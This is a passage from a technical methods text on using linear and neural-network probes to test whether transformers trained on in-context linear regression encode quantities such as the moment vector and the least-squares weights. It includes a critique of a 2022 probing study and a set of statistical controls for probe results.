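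In some small networks, the output weights show which activations to probe. Hagiwara's network computes its prediction from all 204 numbers in its last layer, four at each of 51 positions, and the weight on the first number at the last position was far larger than the rest. The similar network in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) relied mostly on the third number at the last position. Since training can put the same kind of information in different coordinates, each trained network needs its own probe.

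### One probe per prefix length, or one for all

Akyürek and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each n, while Guo and colleagues fitted one probe to all 41 positions of the same type. Separate probes test whether the information is present at each n. A shared probe also requires the transformer to store it in the same format at every n, so it can fail even if every separate probe succeeds. For example, a shared probe for X^T y would do badly if the transformer stored X^T y divided by n.

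A probe shared across positions has more data to fit. The 2,304 fitting prompts of Guo and colleagues give each probe 94,464 activations, though these carry less information than 94,464 independent ones because positions in the same prompt share a weight vector. More data is a weak reason to share a probe here, since prompts are easy to generate. It makes sense to fit separate probes first, then test the n = 10 probe at n = 20, allowing for a change of scale. If it still works, the transformer uses the same directions in activation space at both values of n.

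### Why a linear probe cannot build the moment vector from raw inputs

A linear probe that reads the entire prompt, with every x_i and y_i, has an expected R² of exactly 0 when predicting X^T y, however many prompts the researcher uses. This is because reversing the sign of every input in a noise-free prompt also reverses the sign of the labels, since y_i = w·x_i, and so leaves each product x_i y_i unchanged. The small dataset becomes x1 = (−1, 0), y1 = −2, x2 = (−1, −1) and y2 = −1, and X^T y is still (3, 1).

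Every number the probe reads has changed sign, but the target has not. The two prompts are equally likely when the inputs come from a Gaussian centred on zero, so a linear function loses any accuracy on one prompt that it gains on the other. The best the probe can do is guess the mean. The same argument applies to the weight vector w and the moment matrix S, which also stay the same when all inputs change sign, and it still holds if the labels have symmetric noise.

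A linear probe for X^T y would therefore fail on an early activation that contains only copies of the examples. This fits Akyürek and colleagues' finding that their probes decoded the targets poorly from the input layer.

One layer of multiplication is enough to change this, and feed-forward layers can multiply. They usually contain a smooth nonlinearity called GeLU, which is close to a/2 + a²/√(2π) for small a. The squared term makes multiplication possible, as Akyürek and colleagues proved:

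ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)).

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.0195, close to the true product of 0.02. For a = 1 and b = 2, it is 0.25 instead of 2, so a network has to scale its inputs down before the nonlinearity and scale the result up afterwards.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it can multiply x_i and y_i only if both are at the same position. The usual prompt format puts them at neighbouring positions, so attention has to bring them together first. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found this step in their work on dynamical systems, where each token is one state and the target is the next. After training, a linear probe could recover the token at position 49 almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output at position 50. Its error rose quickly for earlier tokens, which the task did not require. When they hid part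 of the state, so that predicting the next token required a longer history, the same probe could also recover the tokens at positions 46 to 48.

Guo and colleagues use the same requirement to argue that a one-layer transformer with inputs and labels at separate positions is unlikely to perform even one step of gradient descent, because the step needs the product y_j x_j. They trained such a transformer on linear regression, and its error was about the same as a trivial predictor's.

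A linear probe for X^T y can therefore jump from an R² of 0 to a high value within a layer or two. The jump is good evidence that the transformer multiplied inputs by labels, but it doesn't show whether the transformer also added up the products.

### The pooling problem

Suppose each label position holds its own product x_i y_i and the transformer never adds them. On the small dataset, the position of y1 holds (2, 0) and the position of y2 holds (1, 1). Some probes average the activations over positions before applying a linear map. The average here is (1.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by 2 gives (3, 1), the moment vector. In general,

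n · (1/n) · (x_1 y_1 + … + x_n y_n) = X^T y,

so the probe reaches an R² of 1 by performing the sum itself. Its success shows that the transformer formed the products, and nothing about whether it added them up. A probe that learns its own weights for the average, such as the position-attention probe of Akyürek and colleagues, can do the same by giving all label positions equal weight. So can one that reads the activations of all positions side by side.

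A probe that reads only the position of y_n can't borrow products from elsewhere. If that position holds only x_n, y_n and their product, the best linear probe for X^T y reaches an R² of

(n + d + 1) / (n(d + 2)),

again for noise-free labels and standard Gaussian inputs and weights. With 20 examples and d = 20, this is 0.09, against 1 for the averaging probe. It isn't zero because all the products share the same w, so the last one carries a little information about the others. A researcher who fits both probes can read a good deal from the gap. If both score close to 1, the total is available at a single position. If only the averaging probe does, the products are still scattered.

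Guo and colleagues' shared probe avoids this problem because it makes each prediction from a single activation, although it is fitted on data from many positions.

The linear probe could still be doing the summing, if attention copies all the products to the last position and stores them there separately. For n = 20 and d = 20, the products take 400 numbers, which fit into a 512-dimensional activation. For n = 40 they take 800, which do not fit, so a high R² at a single position on long prompts is strong evidence that the transformer did at least part of the summing.

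### How many prompts the fit needs

Ordinary least squares fitted to 512-number activations from 1,000 prompts reaches an in-sample R² of about 0.51 even if the activations are pure noise. Once we subtract the mean, the 1,000 target values can vary in 999 independent directions. The 512 coefficients let the probe match the target in 512 of them. A target unrelated to the activations spreads evenly over all 999, so the expected R² is 512/999.

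Held-out prompts expose this, but they also make a real signal look weaker than it is. If the activations and target are Gaussian, fitting p coefficients and a constant on N prompts multiplies the error of the best possible linear map by

(N + 1)(N − 2) / (N(N − p − 2)).

For p = 512 and N = 1,000, this factor is 2.06. The table gives approximate values for a probe on 512-number activations.

| Prompts used for fitting | In-sample R², pure noise | Held-out R², pure noise | Held-out R² if the best linear map has 0.90 |
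|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.85 | −5.97 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | −1.06 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.90 |

With 600 prompts, an almost perfectly readable quantity would look nearly absent. Simulating more prompts fixes this. The extra activations needn't be stored, because ordinary least squares needs only sums of products, as in the in-context problem. The researcher can add each prompt's contribution to a 513 by 513 matrix of products among the activations and a 513 by d matrix of their products with the target, then discard the activations.

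The alternative is to penalise large coefficients, as in ridge regression. Researchers usually set the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the fitting prompts into, say, five groups, fit the probe on four and score it on the fifth, repeat until each group has been held out once, and keep the penalty with the best average score. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents a probing tool, instead penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the probe matrix's singular values, which favours maps that use few directions. This penalty suits a linguistic label with a few classes better than a moment vector with 20 uncorrelated coordinates, for which any map with only five directions has an R² of at most 0.25.

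A ridge penalty mostly suppresses directions in which the activations vary little, so it can hide a weight vector that the transformer stores at small amplitude beside larger, unrelated content. It also changes which direction the probe picks out, which matters for later interventions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes of coordinates, because two networks can do the same computation in different internal coordinates. Unpenalised least squares meets this criterion exactly, since stretching or mixing the coordinates leaves its predictions unchanged, but ridge regression does not. When prompts are this easy to generate, adding data is better than adding a penalty.

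### Linear map or small neural network

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which popularised the method, used linear probes to measure how well a linear boundary separates classes at each layer. A linear probe succeeds only if the activation encodes the quantity in a form that a linear map can read. Later layers can then read the quantity easily, as *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) points out, because they too begin by applying linear maps to the activation. If the probe fails, the activation may still contain the information in another form.

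A small neural network, usually with one hidden layer, can detect some of those other forms. With 512-dimensional activations, 512 hidden units and four target coordinates, it has 264,708 parameters, while a linear probe has 2,052. Akyürek and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe and found that the network predicted the moment vector and the least-squares weights more accurately. They inferred that the transformer encodes both quantities nonlinearly.

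But the network probe may also have finished the computation. In a four-dimensional problem with 40 examples, each of the moment vector's four entries is a sum of 40 products of an input coordinate and a label, which makes 160 products in all. By the GeLU formula above, each product takes three hidden units, so a probe with 512 units has more than the 480 it needs. The raw examples are only 200 numbers, which easily fit into one activation. So a network probe could in principle recover X^T y from an activation that merely stores the prompt. Training might not find this solution, but a high score alone doesn't rule it out. A linear probe has an expected R² of 0 on the same activation, so a high score from a linear probe is much more informative.

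A quadratic probe can recover X^T y exactly from a raw copy of the prompt. Any probe that includes products of activations has this weakness, even if its name suggests something simpler. For example, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* proves that MASC, a probe from earlier work with a simple geometric interpretation, is quadratic in the activations.

A network probe is still worth trying. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to decode the state of each Othello square from the activations of a transformer trained on move sequences. Linear probes did poorly, and network probes did much better. On a transformer with random parameters, network probes barely improved on linear ones, with error rates of 25 to 26 percent at every layer. The gain therefore depended on the trained activations, not just on the probe's extra flexibility.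 This comparison is weaker evidence for regression targets, because a probe can nearly compute those itself with a few multiplications.

One compromise is to vary the size of the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes proposals to report a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. It also describes a proposal to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the property given the activations, so that a probe with a longer description scores worse. In the regression setting, the researcher can plot R² against the number of hidden units, starting from zero. If a few units are enough, the probe is probably correcting a mild distortion. If R² keeps rising until there are enough units to form every product, the probe is probably doing the regression itself.

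### Why a transformer might store these quantities linearly

Trained models often hold information in linear form, and there are some arguments for why they should. The simplest, from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that a classifier's output layer is linear, so the last activation has to separate the classes linearly. For an in-context learner, a linear probe on the final activation at the query position can therefore always recover the model's prediction. The argument doesn't apply to the weight vector, because the output layer doesn't require it.

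In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) extend the argument to earlier layers. Attention also passes information between positions through linear maps, and they prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. To test this, they trained a transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe worked in those runs.

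The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, which assumes that a linear map can decode the feature. The theorem doesn't show which quantities a transformer will pass on in a linearly decodable form. Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinearity after their first linear map, so they can use information that no linear probe would find.

The case for a linear probe is stronger for the moment vector. Attention applies the same linear map to the vector at each position and takes a weighted sum of the results. If the label positions encode the products x_i y_i linearly and attention weights them evenly, the activation encodes X^T y / n linearly too. A linear probe should then find it unless other content overlaps with it. So if linear probes fail at every layer and position, the transformer probably doesn't compute the moment vector this way.

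There is some evidence that transformers do not encode the weight vector linearly. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on the smallest possible version of the task, with one example and d = 1, so that the weight is y1/x1. It used a training method that encouraged sparse, modular connections. Several neurons were correlated with the weight, but the encoding was nonlinear and no single neuron determined the weight. This is one small network with an unusual training method, but the result makes a failed linear probe for w hard to interpret.

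### Repeats and reporting

Ordinary least squares has no random starting point, so repeating the fit on the same data gives the same probe, but a neural network probe depends on its initial parameters. To account for this, *DirectProbe* (2021) trains each classifier ten times from different starting points and reports the average accuracy, after choosing the classifier's settings with cross-validation.

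The transformer's training seed probably matters more than the probe's. In Hagiwara's experiments, runs with similar test errors could differ a lot in the correlation that would indicate division by the input variance. A claim about what training produces therefore needs several transformers, because fitting ten probes to one transformer gives a precise result only for that transformer.

Results are easiest to interpret as held-out R² for every combination of layer and prefix length n. With 16 layers and 40 prefix lengths, that is 640 values per target. Reporting the best of them would exaggerate the score, so the researcher should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report R² on another. With 256 test prompts, a single-coordinate R² near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, and using more prompts would reduce that error.

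Reporting the probe error at every layer is also more informative than reporting only the best layer. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the probe error for the transformed inputs fell through the lower layers and then rose again, while the error for the ridge prediction fell all the way to the output. In one of their transformers, the transformed input was most readable at layer 5 at the input positions and at layer 6 at the label positions, and the ridge prediction started to improve from layer 7. Reporting only the best layer for each target would hide that the transformed inputs become harder to read out in the upper layers, where the transformer seems to have overwritten them or changed their format after using them.

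## A worked case: the 2022 probes for weights and moments

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues probed a trained transformer for the moment vector X^T y and the least-squares weight vector, and found both. Their paper covers the experiment in about a page and a short appendix. The result is easy to misread because the encoding they inferred was nonlinear and the "moment" they decoded was a vector. Several details of the probe also affect how much we can conclude from its success.

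### The transformer and its targets

The regression problems had d = 4, and each prompt held 40 pairs in 80 positions. Akyürek and colleagues report no separate data settings for these problems, so the Gaussian inputs, Gaussian weights and noise-free labels of their main experiments presumably apply here. For the main experiments, they chose a transformer with 16 layers and a width of 512. The layer axis of the probing plots runs from 0, the input layer, to 16, which confirms that the d = 4 model also had 16 layers. They don't state that model's width, and the 512 in the appendix is the width of the probe.

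Sixteen layers are more than the task needs. In a separate sweep over problems with d from 1 to 20, 8 layers were always enough to bring the predictions closer to least squares than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1. A width of 32 was also enough. The layers at which the probes succeed are therefore specific to one oversized network, and a smaller one would have to do the same work in fewer layers.

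The 2022 probes had two targets, the least-squares weights and the data moments, both computed after every number of examples n. From the fourth example on, the least-squares weights equal the true w, so only the first three values of n can show whether the transformer holds an estimate that differs from the true w.

The transformer may not use exactly the least-squares weights. In a d = 8 model, Akyürek and colleagues found that predictions were not exactly linear in the query when the number of examples, n, was below d, and became more linear as n increased. No single weight vector can therefore account for all of the model's predictions on prompts with n below d.

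### A probe with learned attention

They fitted a separate probe for each target, layer and n. The probe applies a linear map to the activation at every position, takes a weighted average over positions, and passes the average to a readout. The weights come from a softmax over 80 learned scores, one per position, and are the same for every prompt. The readout is either a linear layer or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. They trained each probe to minimise squared error and picked its learning rate on validation data. A full grid of 17 layers, 40 values of n, two targets and two readouts would take 2,720 probes.

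A single fit gives both the held-out error, which measures whether a target is decodable, and the learned weights, which show where the probe found it. But averaging before the readout also makes the probe subject to the pooling problem from the previous section.

At the input layer, each position holds only an input or a label, and averaging with equal weights merges the examples into what looks like a single one. In the small dataset, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (2, 1) and the labels 2 and 1 become 3, up to a common scale. The readout therefore has only one equation, 2·w1 + w2 = 3, for two unknowns.

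For d = 4, one equation in four unknowns limits the R² for the true weights to 0.25 for any readout. A linear readout gets 0, by the sign-reversal argument in the previous section.

Akyürek and colleagues found poor decoding at the input layer and took it as a sign that success in later layers is non-trivial. But the probe's design guarantees this failure once there are a few examples, so the check is weaker than it looks. If a later layer only copied all the raw examples into one position, the probe could put all its weight there, and the network readout could compute the products itself.

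### What became decodable, and where

The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. For n below four, the probes put most of their weight on the position of y_n, the latest label. Once n reached d, they spread it evenly over the label positions from y4 on.

The result for small n fits a transformer that updates its estimate as examples arrive. The learned scores cover all 80 positions, so a probe for the estimate after two examples could have used any later activation. The probe relied mainly on y2, the first position where both pairs are available. This suggests that the two-example estimate was easiest to read there and that later positions did not contain an equally good copy. The evidence is modest, because three examples with d = 4 are only 15 numbers, and an activation at the latest label could easily hold all of them in raw form.

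For the weights, attention spread evenly across positions from n = 4 onward has a harmless explanation. Every later label position can hold the same w, and averaging many imperfect copies reduces the error.

That explanation doesn't work for the moment vector, which changes with every new example. Akyürek and colleagues describe the same attention pattern for both targets, and for X^T y that pattern is close to what a pooling probe would need. If each label position held only its own product x_i y_i, a probe that averaged the products from y4 to y40 in a 40-example prompt would miss three of them and still reach an R² of 0.99. So for long prompts, the result doesn't show whether the transformer ever added up the products.

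The 2022 paper notes that the probes find the moment vector in an earlier layer than the weights, which matches the order in both of its constructions. This is weak evidence for either construction, because a network that computes simple functions of the data before complicated ones would show the same order whichever regression algorithm it used.

The two targets also overlap. For n of at least four, the squared correlation between a coordinate of X^T y and the matching true weight is

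n / (n + d + 1).

With d = 4, this R² is 0.44 at n = 4 and 0.89 at n = 40. If a linear probe can decode X^T y perfectly at layer 7 on a 40-example prompt, it can also decode w at that layer with an R² of 0.89. The improvement in decoding w at layer 12 must then come from either short prompts or the last 11 percent of the variance on long ones. Akyürek and colleagues plot one error per layer and don't explain how they combined the values of n, so readers can't tell which.

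Conversely, once w is decodable at layer 12, X^T y is largely decodable on long prompts too, whether or not the transformer has kept it. Decoding X^T y at layer 7 is more informative because w is not yet accurately decodable there.

### How nonlinear the encoding is

Because the network readout had a lower error than the linear one for both targets, Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the encoding is nonlinear, unlike in their constructions. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that transformers store regression weights along linear directions.

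But "nonlinear" covers a wide range of encodings, including some that are almost linear. Suppose the activation stores the direction of w and its length separately, so that (2, −1) becomes (0.89, −0.45) and 2.24. A network readout can multiply the two and recover w exactly. A linear readout can only scale the direction by the same length for every prompt, but for Gaussian weights with d = 4 it still reaches an R² of 0.88. At the other extreme, the activation could hold only raw examples, and a network readout would still be more accurate than a linear one because it could do the regression itself.

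The size of its advantage would help tell these cases apart, but the published errors are hard to interpret. The plots show mean squared error, with axis labels up to 0.06 for X^T y and 0.04 for the weights. With standard Gaussian weights, always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 per weight when n is at least four. For a coordinate of X^T y, the error is 6 at n = 1 and 1,800 at n = 40. A linear readout of the input layer can't beat guessing, so its error should be far above the range of either axis. Either Akyürek and colleagues rescaled the errors without describing how, or the plots cut off the worst values. Without knowing the scale, readers can't convert an error of 0.02 into an R².

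Trying readouts with fewer hidden units, as the previous section suggested, would have helped, but they used only the one with 512.

### A moment vector, not a moment matrix

Akyürek and colleagues write in their abstract that the learner encodes "moment matrices", and they use the phrase again when they discuss the control. The target they define and plot is X^T Y, which would be a matrix with one column per label if each example had several labels. Here each example has one label, so the target is the moment vector, which has four numbers.

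A reader could misread "moment matrix" as S = X^T X, which has 10 distinct entries for d = 4. Evidence that a transformer represents S would bear on whether it corrects for correlations between the inputs, as ridge regression and Newton's method do. Finding the moment vector doesn't help answer that question, because plain gradient descent computes it too. Akyürek and colleagues report no probe for S, so their experiment provides no evidence on whether the transformer represents it.

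### The control trained on one weight vector

For the control, they trained another transformer on problems in which w was always the all-ones vector. They then gave it prompts with random Gaussian w, as in the main experiment, and fitted probes for the same targets. The probes had much higher error on this model. In the main plots, a dashed line for each target marks the best result any control probe achieved, which is a stricter comparison than one made layer by layer.

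The control transformer can predict perfectly without looking at any examples. If w is always (1, 1), the label is the sum of the input's coordinates, so the model predicts 1 for the query (1, 0), although the examples in the small dataset imply 2. Probing with random weights changes the relation between inputs and labels but not the typical size of the labels, whose average variance is 4 in both settings when d = 4.

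The probe did worse on the control model, so its success in the main experiment depends on what the transformer learned from training on varied weight vectors, not only on the architecture and the probe's flexibility. If the probe could extract X^T y or w from any trained transformer of this type, it would have done equally well on both models.

The comparison with the control model does not show that the main transformer computed either target. Training did not reward the control model for moving information between positions, since each prediction depends only on the input at its own position. Its examples may therefore stay at separate positions, or later layers may overwrite them. If they stay separate, the averaging step merges them just as it does at the input layer, and the probe fails for the same reason.

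The main transformer has to bring inputs and labels together to make useful predictions. It might compute X^T y from them, or only collect them at one position and leave the products to the network readout. The control model would have a higher probe error in either case, so comparing the two models can't show which the main transformer does.

The attention maps are consistent with information being scattered across positions in the control model. Judging by the maps' colour scales, the probes for w put a weight of at least 0.75 on one position in the main transformer, but less than 0.6 on every position in the control. Apparently, no single position in the control was nearly as useful to the probes as the latest label was in the main model.

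### Later probes

A brief search found no direct replication of this experiment. Among the studies discussed so far, the closest follow-up is by Guo and colleagues, who probed for transformed inputs and ridge predictions, among other targets, but not for X^T y or the weight vector. Their control gave the probe only the raw input x_i, at both the input and the label positions, instead of layer 0. This shows how much of a target a linear map can recover from the current input alone.

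For the transformed inputs, that baseline can be well above zero, because a nonlinear function of x_i may still be partly linear. For the ridge prediction, it should be close to zero, because x_i contains no information about w. Readers can also compare the normalised errors with the error of always guessing zero, a comparison the 2022 plots don't allow.

The same search found no later experiment that probed an in-context regression model for S itself. The closest is the 2023 work on dynamical systems in which von Oswald and colleagues probed for inputs multiplied by (S + λI)^-1.

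A probe for S would need a different design from the one used in 2022. Each term of S is the outer product of an input with itself, so a feed-forward layer can form it at a single position, without attention. A probe that averages over positions could then add up these terms and decode S from the first layer, even if the transformer never summed them. A probe that reads only the activation at the latest label would avoid this problem.

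## Controls: separating what the model computed from what the probe computed

Akyürek and colleagues also probed a transformer trained on one fixed weight vector. The probe's error was higher than on the main transformer, which shows that training on varied weights matters but doesn't establish what the main transformer computed. Establishing that requires several controls, because each tests a different explanation for the probe's score.

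| Control | Explanation it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw prompt | The probe computes the target from the examples | The raw prompt gives a similar score |
| Same probe on an untrained network | The architecture alone makes the target readable | Training adds little or nothing |
| Random or scrambled targets | The probe could fit many other targets equally well | The control target scores nearly as high |
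| Description length | The probe needs a lot of data or many parameters | A long code despite a good score |
| Hand-built transformer that holds the target | The method misses quantities that are present | A low score on the hand-built network |
| Linear probe given only X^T y | A score for w reflects the moment vector | The activations barely beat it |

### The raw prompt as a baseline

Comparing later layers with the input layer takes the least work of any control, but regression models pass it too easily. As the worked case showed, linear and averaging probes do badly at the input layer regardless of what the later layers contain.

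A fairer baseline gives the probe all the example numbers together, as if the transformer had only copied the whole prompt into one activation. A linear probe still scores 0, but a large enough neural network probe could compute every product in X^T y. This baseline measures whether fitting finds that solution. If the probe reaches an R² of 0.80 on the raw numbers and 0.82 on layer 7, the transformer's first seven layers have contributed almost nothing to the score.

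The comparison is only fair if both probes are the same size and are fitted on the same number of prompts. Even then, a gap between the probes does not prove that the transformer did the regression, because it might only have rescaled the raw examples in a way that makes them easier for the probe to multiply.

### An untrained network of the same shape

An untrained network has the same layers and widths as the trained one but random parameters. If a probe does equally well on both, training did not create whatever the probe relies on.

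A high probe score doesn't by itself show that the model learned to compute the quantity being probed. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, where Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each state at every step. A linear probe recovered these probabilities with a held-out R² of 0.925 in the easiest setting. Its error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.029, compared with 0.032 for a probe on an untrained transformer and 0.027 for a probe given only the last four tokens. From the R² alone, a reader would probably have concluded that the transformer had learned to track the hidden states.

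A different measurement did distinguish the networks. Abdullah X grouped the activations into four clusters and estimated how often the process moves from one state to another. Training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221 in the medium setting, but the improvement in the easy setting was within the variation between runs. The experiment used only five random seeds and very small networks, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks, but the R² of 0.925 is still a good reason for caution.

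An untrained regression transformer would also score above 0. Its attention weights usually start nearly equal, so attention returns roughly the average input and the average label. A random feed-forward layer then produces something close to their product among its outputs. With noise-free labels and standard Gaussian inputs and weights, this product predicts X^T y as well as a single example's product x_i y_i does. For d = 4, that is an R² of 0.38 after 4 examples and 0.19 after 40. Researchers should measure this baseline at each layer, on several random initialisations.

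If the probe is more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, its accuracy depends on something that training changed. But training may only have gathered the examples in one place, which would also help a probe that is itself a neural network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe could learn labels that have nothing to do with language. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control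 task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher but was also much better at memorising. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during fitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

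Selectivity can also help interpret a tie in accuracy between a trained and an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network given the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang inferred that probes on the untrained network rely more on word identity, so similar accuracy does not mean the two networks hold the same information.

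Every regression prompt is new, so the probe has no fixed vocabulary to memorise. The simplest random control shuffles the targets among prompts, which should bring the held-out R² to 0 or below. If R² stays clearly above 0, the test prompts have probably leaked into the fitting set. But this control can't show whether the probe itself computes X^T y, because no computation on a prompt could predict its shuffled target.

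A better analogue of the control task is a scrambled moment vector, which is of no use to a regression algorithm. Half of the example positions get a plus sign and half get a minus sign, the signs stay the same for every prompt, and the target is the signed sum of the products x_i y_i. On the small dataset, with a plus for the first example and a minus for the second, this is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), while X^T y is (3, 1). The signed sum takes as many multiplications as X^T y, and for Gaussian inputs and weights it is uncorrelated with both X^T y and w.

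This control fills a gap left by the single-position test, which can't rule out that one activation stores all the products separately and leaves the summing to a linear probe. In that case, the probe would recover the signed sum as accurately as X^T y, and its selectivity would be 0. If the transformer had added up the products and kept only the total, the signed sum would be unreadable. (An averaging probe with positive weights can't form a signed sum, so the control doesn't work for that design.)

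A probe sometimes scores high on a control target, even one with random labels, because the network contains the information needed to predict it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) made this point after its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Similarly, a decodable signed sum shows that its separate components are available in the network, not that the probe is too powerful in general.

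Shuffling labels within groups measures how well a probe can score from a simpler shortcut alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states along a chain of reasoning steps, where a state's position helps to predict its label. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled-label control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average margin was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

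In regression, the number of examples n can serve as this kind of shortcut. With standard Gaussian inputs, each diagonal entry of S has mean n and variance 2n. If one probe covers every n from 1 to 40, predicting n for these entries gives an R² of 0.76, even if the activation contains nothing else about S. Shuffling the targets among prompts with the same n preserves this baseline, so the real probe has to score above 0.76 to show that the activation contains more about S than n.

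### Description length

A probe should need less data to read a quantity that the model clearly encodes than to learn the computation itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) introduced a way to measure this difference.

They imagined a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first small block of labels without a probe. Both sides then fit a probe to that block and use it to compress the next one, refitting after each block on all the labels sent so far. The faster the probe learns, the fewer bits the sender needs in total. Their second method, a variational code, also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters, and it gave similar results.

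On ELMo's input layer, their network probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. When they varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all 10. In a separate experiment with more part-of-speech data, ELMo's first layer was only slightly more accurate than a version with random weights (97.8% against 95.7%), but its code was much shorter (192 kilobits against 294).

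Voita and Titov defined the method for categorical labels. For a regression target, a researcher can round the values to a fixed precision and assume that the probe's errors are Gaussian. A probe with held-out R² then saves about ½·log2(1/(1 − R²)) bits per value compared with guessing the mean. The saving is 1 bit at an R² of 0.75 and 3.3 bits at 0.99. The researcher has to fix the precision first, because the saving can otherwise become arbitrarily large for a noise-free target.

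If an activation of 512 numbers encodes X^T y linearly and without error, a linear probe recovers it exactly from 513 prompts in general position, so almost all later prompts take few bits to transmit. A network probe that has to learn the multiplications would predict many prompts poorly at first, and those would take more bits. But description length only measures how easily a probe can predict the target. If a transformer stored the separate products in a format the probe can read easily, the code for X^T y would be short even though the transformer never added them up.

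### A positive control: a transformer with known contents

The controls so far test whether a high score is misleading. Researchers can also check whether a low score is misleading by running the whole procedure on a transformer known to encode the target.

The constructions by Akyürek and colleagues can supply a positive control. Their gradient step on one example is a chain of nine operations, each of which fits into one layer, and the seventh writes the updated weight vector at the label position. A linear probe should therefore reach an R² close to 1 there. If it doesn't, the cause may be too few prompts, too large a penalty, or the wrong position or target.

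A linear probe should find the new weight vector two operations before the transformer computes it. By the fifth operation, the label position holds the old weight vector and the error multiplied by the input, and the new weight vector is a linear combination of these two. The same could happen in a trained transformer, so the first layer at which a linear probe finds w is not necessarily the layer that computes it.

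The construction is also a demanding test of the fitting procedure because its activations mix very large and very small values. It adds a very large constant to padding entries to make layer normalisation harmless, and it shrinks numbers before multiplying them. A ridge penalty could easily make the probe miss the small values. Mixing the coordinates with a random invertible matrix and adding unrelated signals would make the test more realistic.

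A hand-built network that doesn't contain the target is also a useful control. In the linear-attention construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each position holds only an input and its remaining label. By the sign-reversal argument, a linear probe for w at any single position should score 0, even though the network makes exactly the same predictions as gradient descent. If the probing procedure finds a weight vector there, it would probably find one in a trained transformer too, whether or not the transformer computed one.

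Neither network shows how weak a signal the probe can detect in a trained transformer's activations. To measure this, the researcher can add a copy of the target to those activations in random directions, and reduce its strength until the probe no longer finds it. If the probe fails on the original activations, that rules out a linear copy of the target above that strength.

### How well the moment vector alone predicts the weights

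A high score for w can be misleading even when all these controls come out well, because w is correlated with X^T y. If the inputs and weights are standard normal and the labels have no noise, the squared correlation is n/(n + d + 1), the formula used in the worked case. The formula follows from a short calculation with Gaussian moments and does not come from the probing papers.

1. The labels are y = X w, so the moment vector is X^T y = S w.
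2. The inputs and weights have no preferred direction, so the best linear map from S w to w multiplies the whole vector by one number. The R² is then the squared correlation between a weight w_j and the matching entry of S w.
3. The covariance of the two is the mean of S_jj. This entry is a sum of n squared inputs, each with mean 1, so the covariance is n.
4. The variance of the entry of S w is the mean of the sum of squares in row j of S. The diagonal entry contributes n² + 2n and each of the d − 1 other entries contributes n, which gives n(n + d + 1).
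5. The variance of w_j is 1, so

R² = n² / (n(n + d + 1)) = n / (n + d + 1).

With at least d examples, the least-squares weights equal w, so the same baseline applies to both. It gives scores of 0.44 and 0.89 in the worked case, where d = 4, and 0.66 for d = 20 and n = 40. A linear probe could reach these scores on a model that never inverted S or used it in any other way.

The coefficient on X^T y is 1/(n + d + 1), which is the step size that Ahn and colleagues derived as optimal for one layer of linear attention on such inputs. A probe that only matches the baseline has therefore recovered no more than one well-tuned gradient step. Adding a second step raises the baseline a lot. By the same kind of calculation, a linear probe given both X^T y and S X^T y predicts w with an R² of 0.98 for d = 4 and 0.84 for d = 20, again with 40 examples. Because the probe can reach 0.98 in four dimensions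 without the inverse of S, a score that high is weak evidence that a model inverted S.

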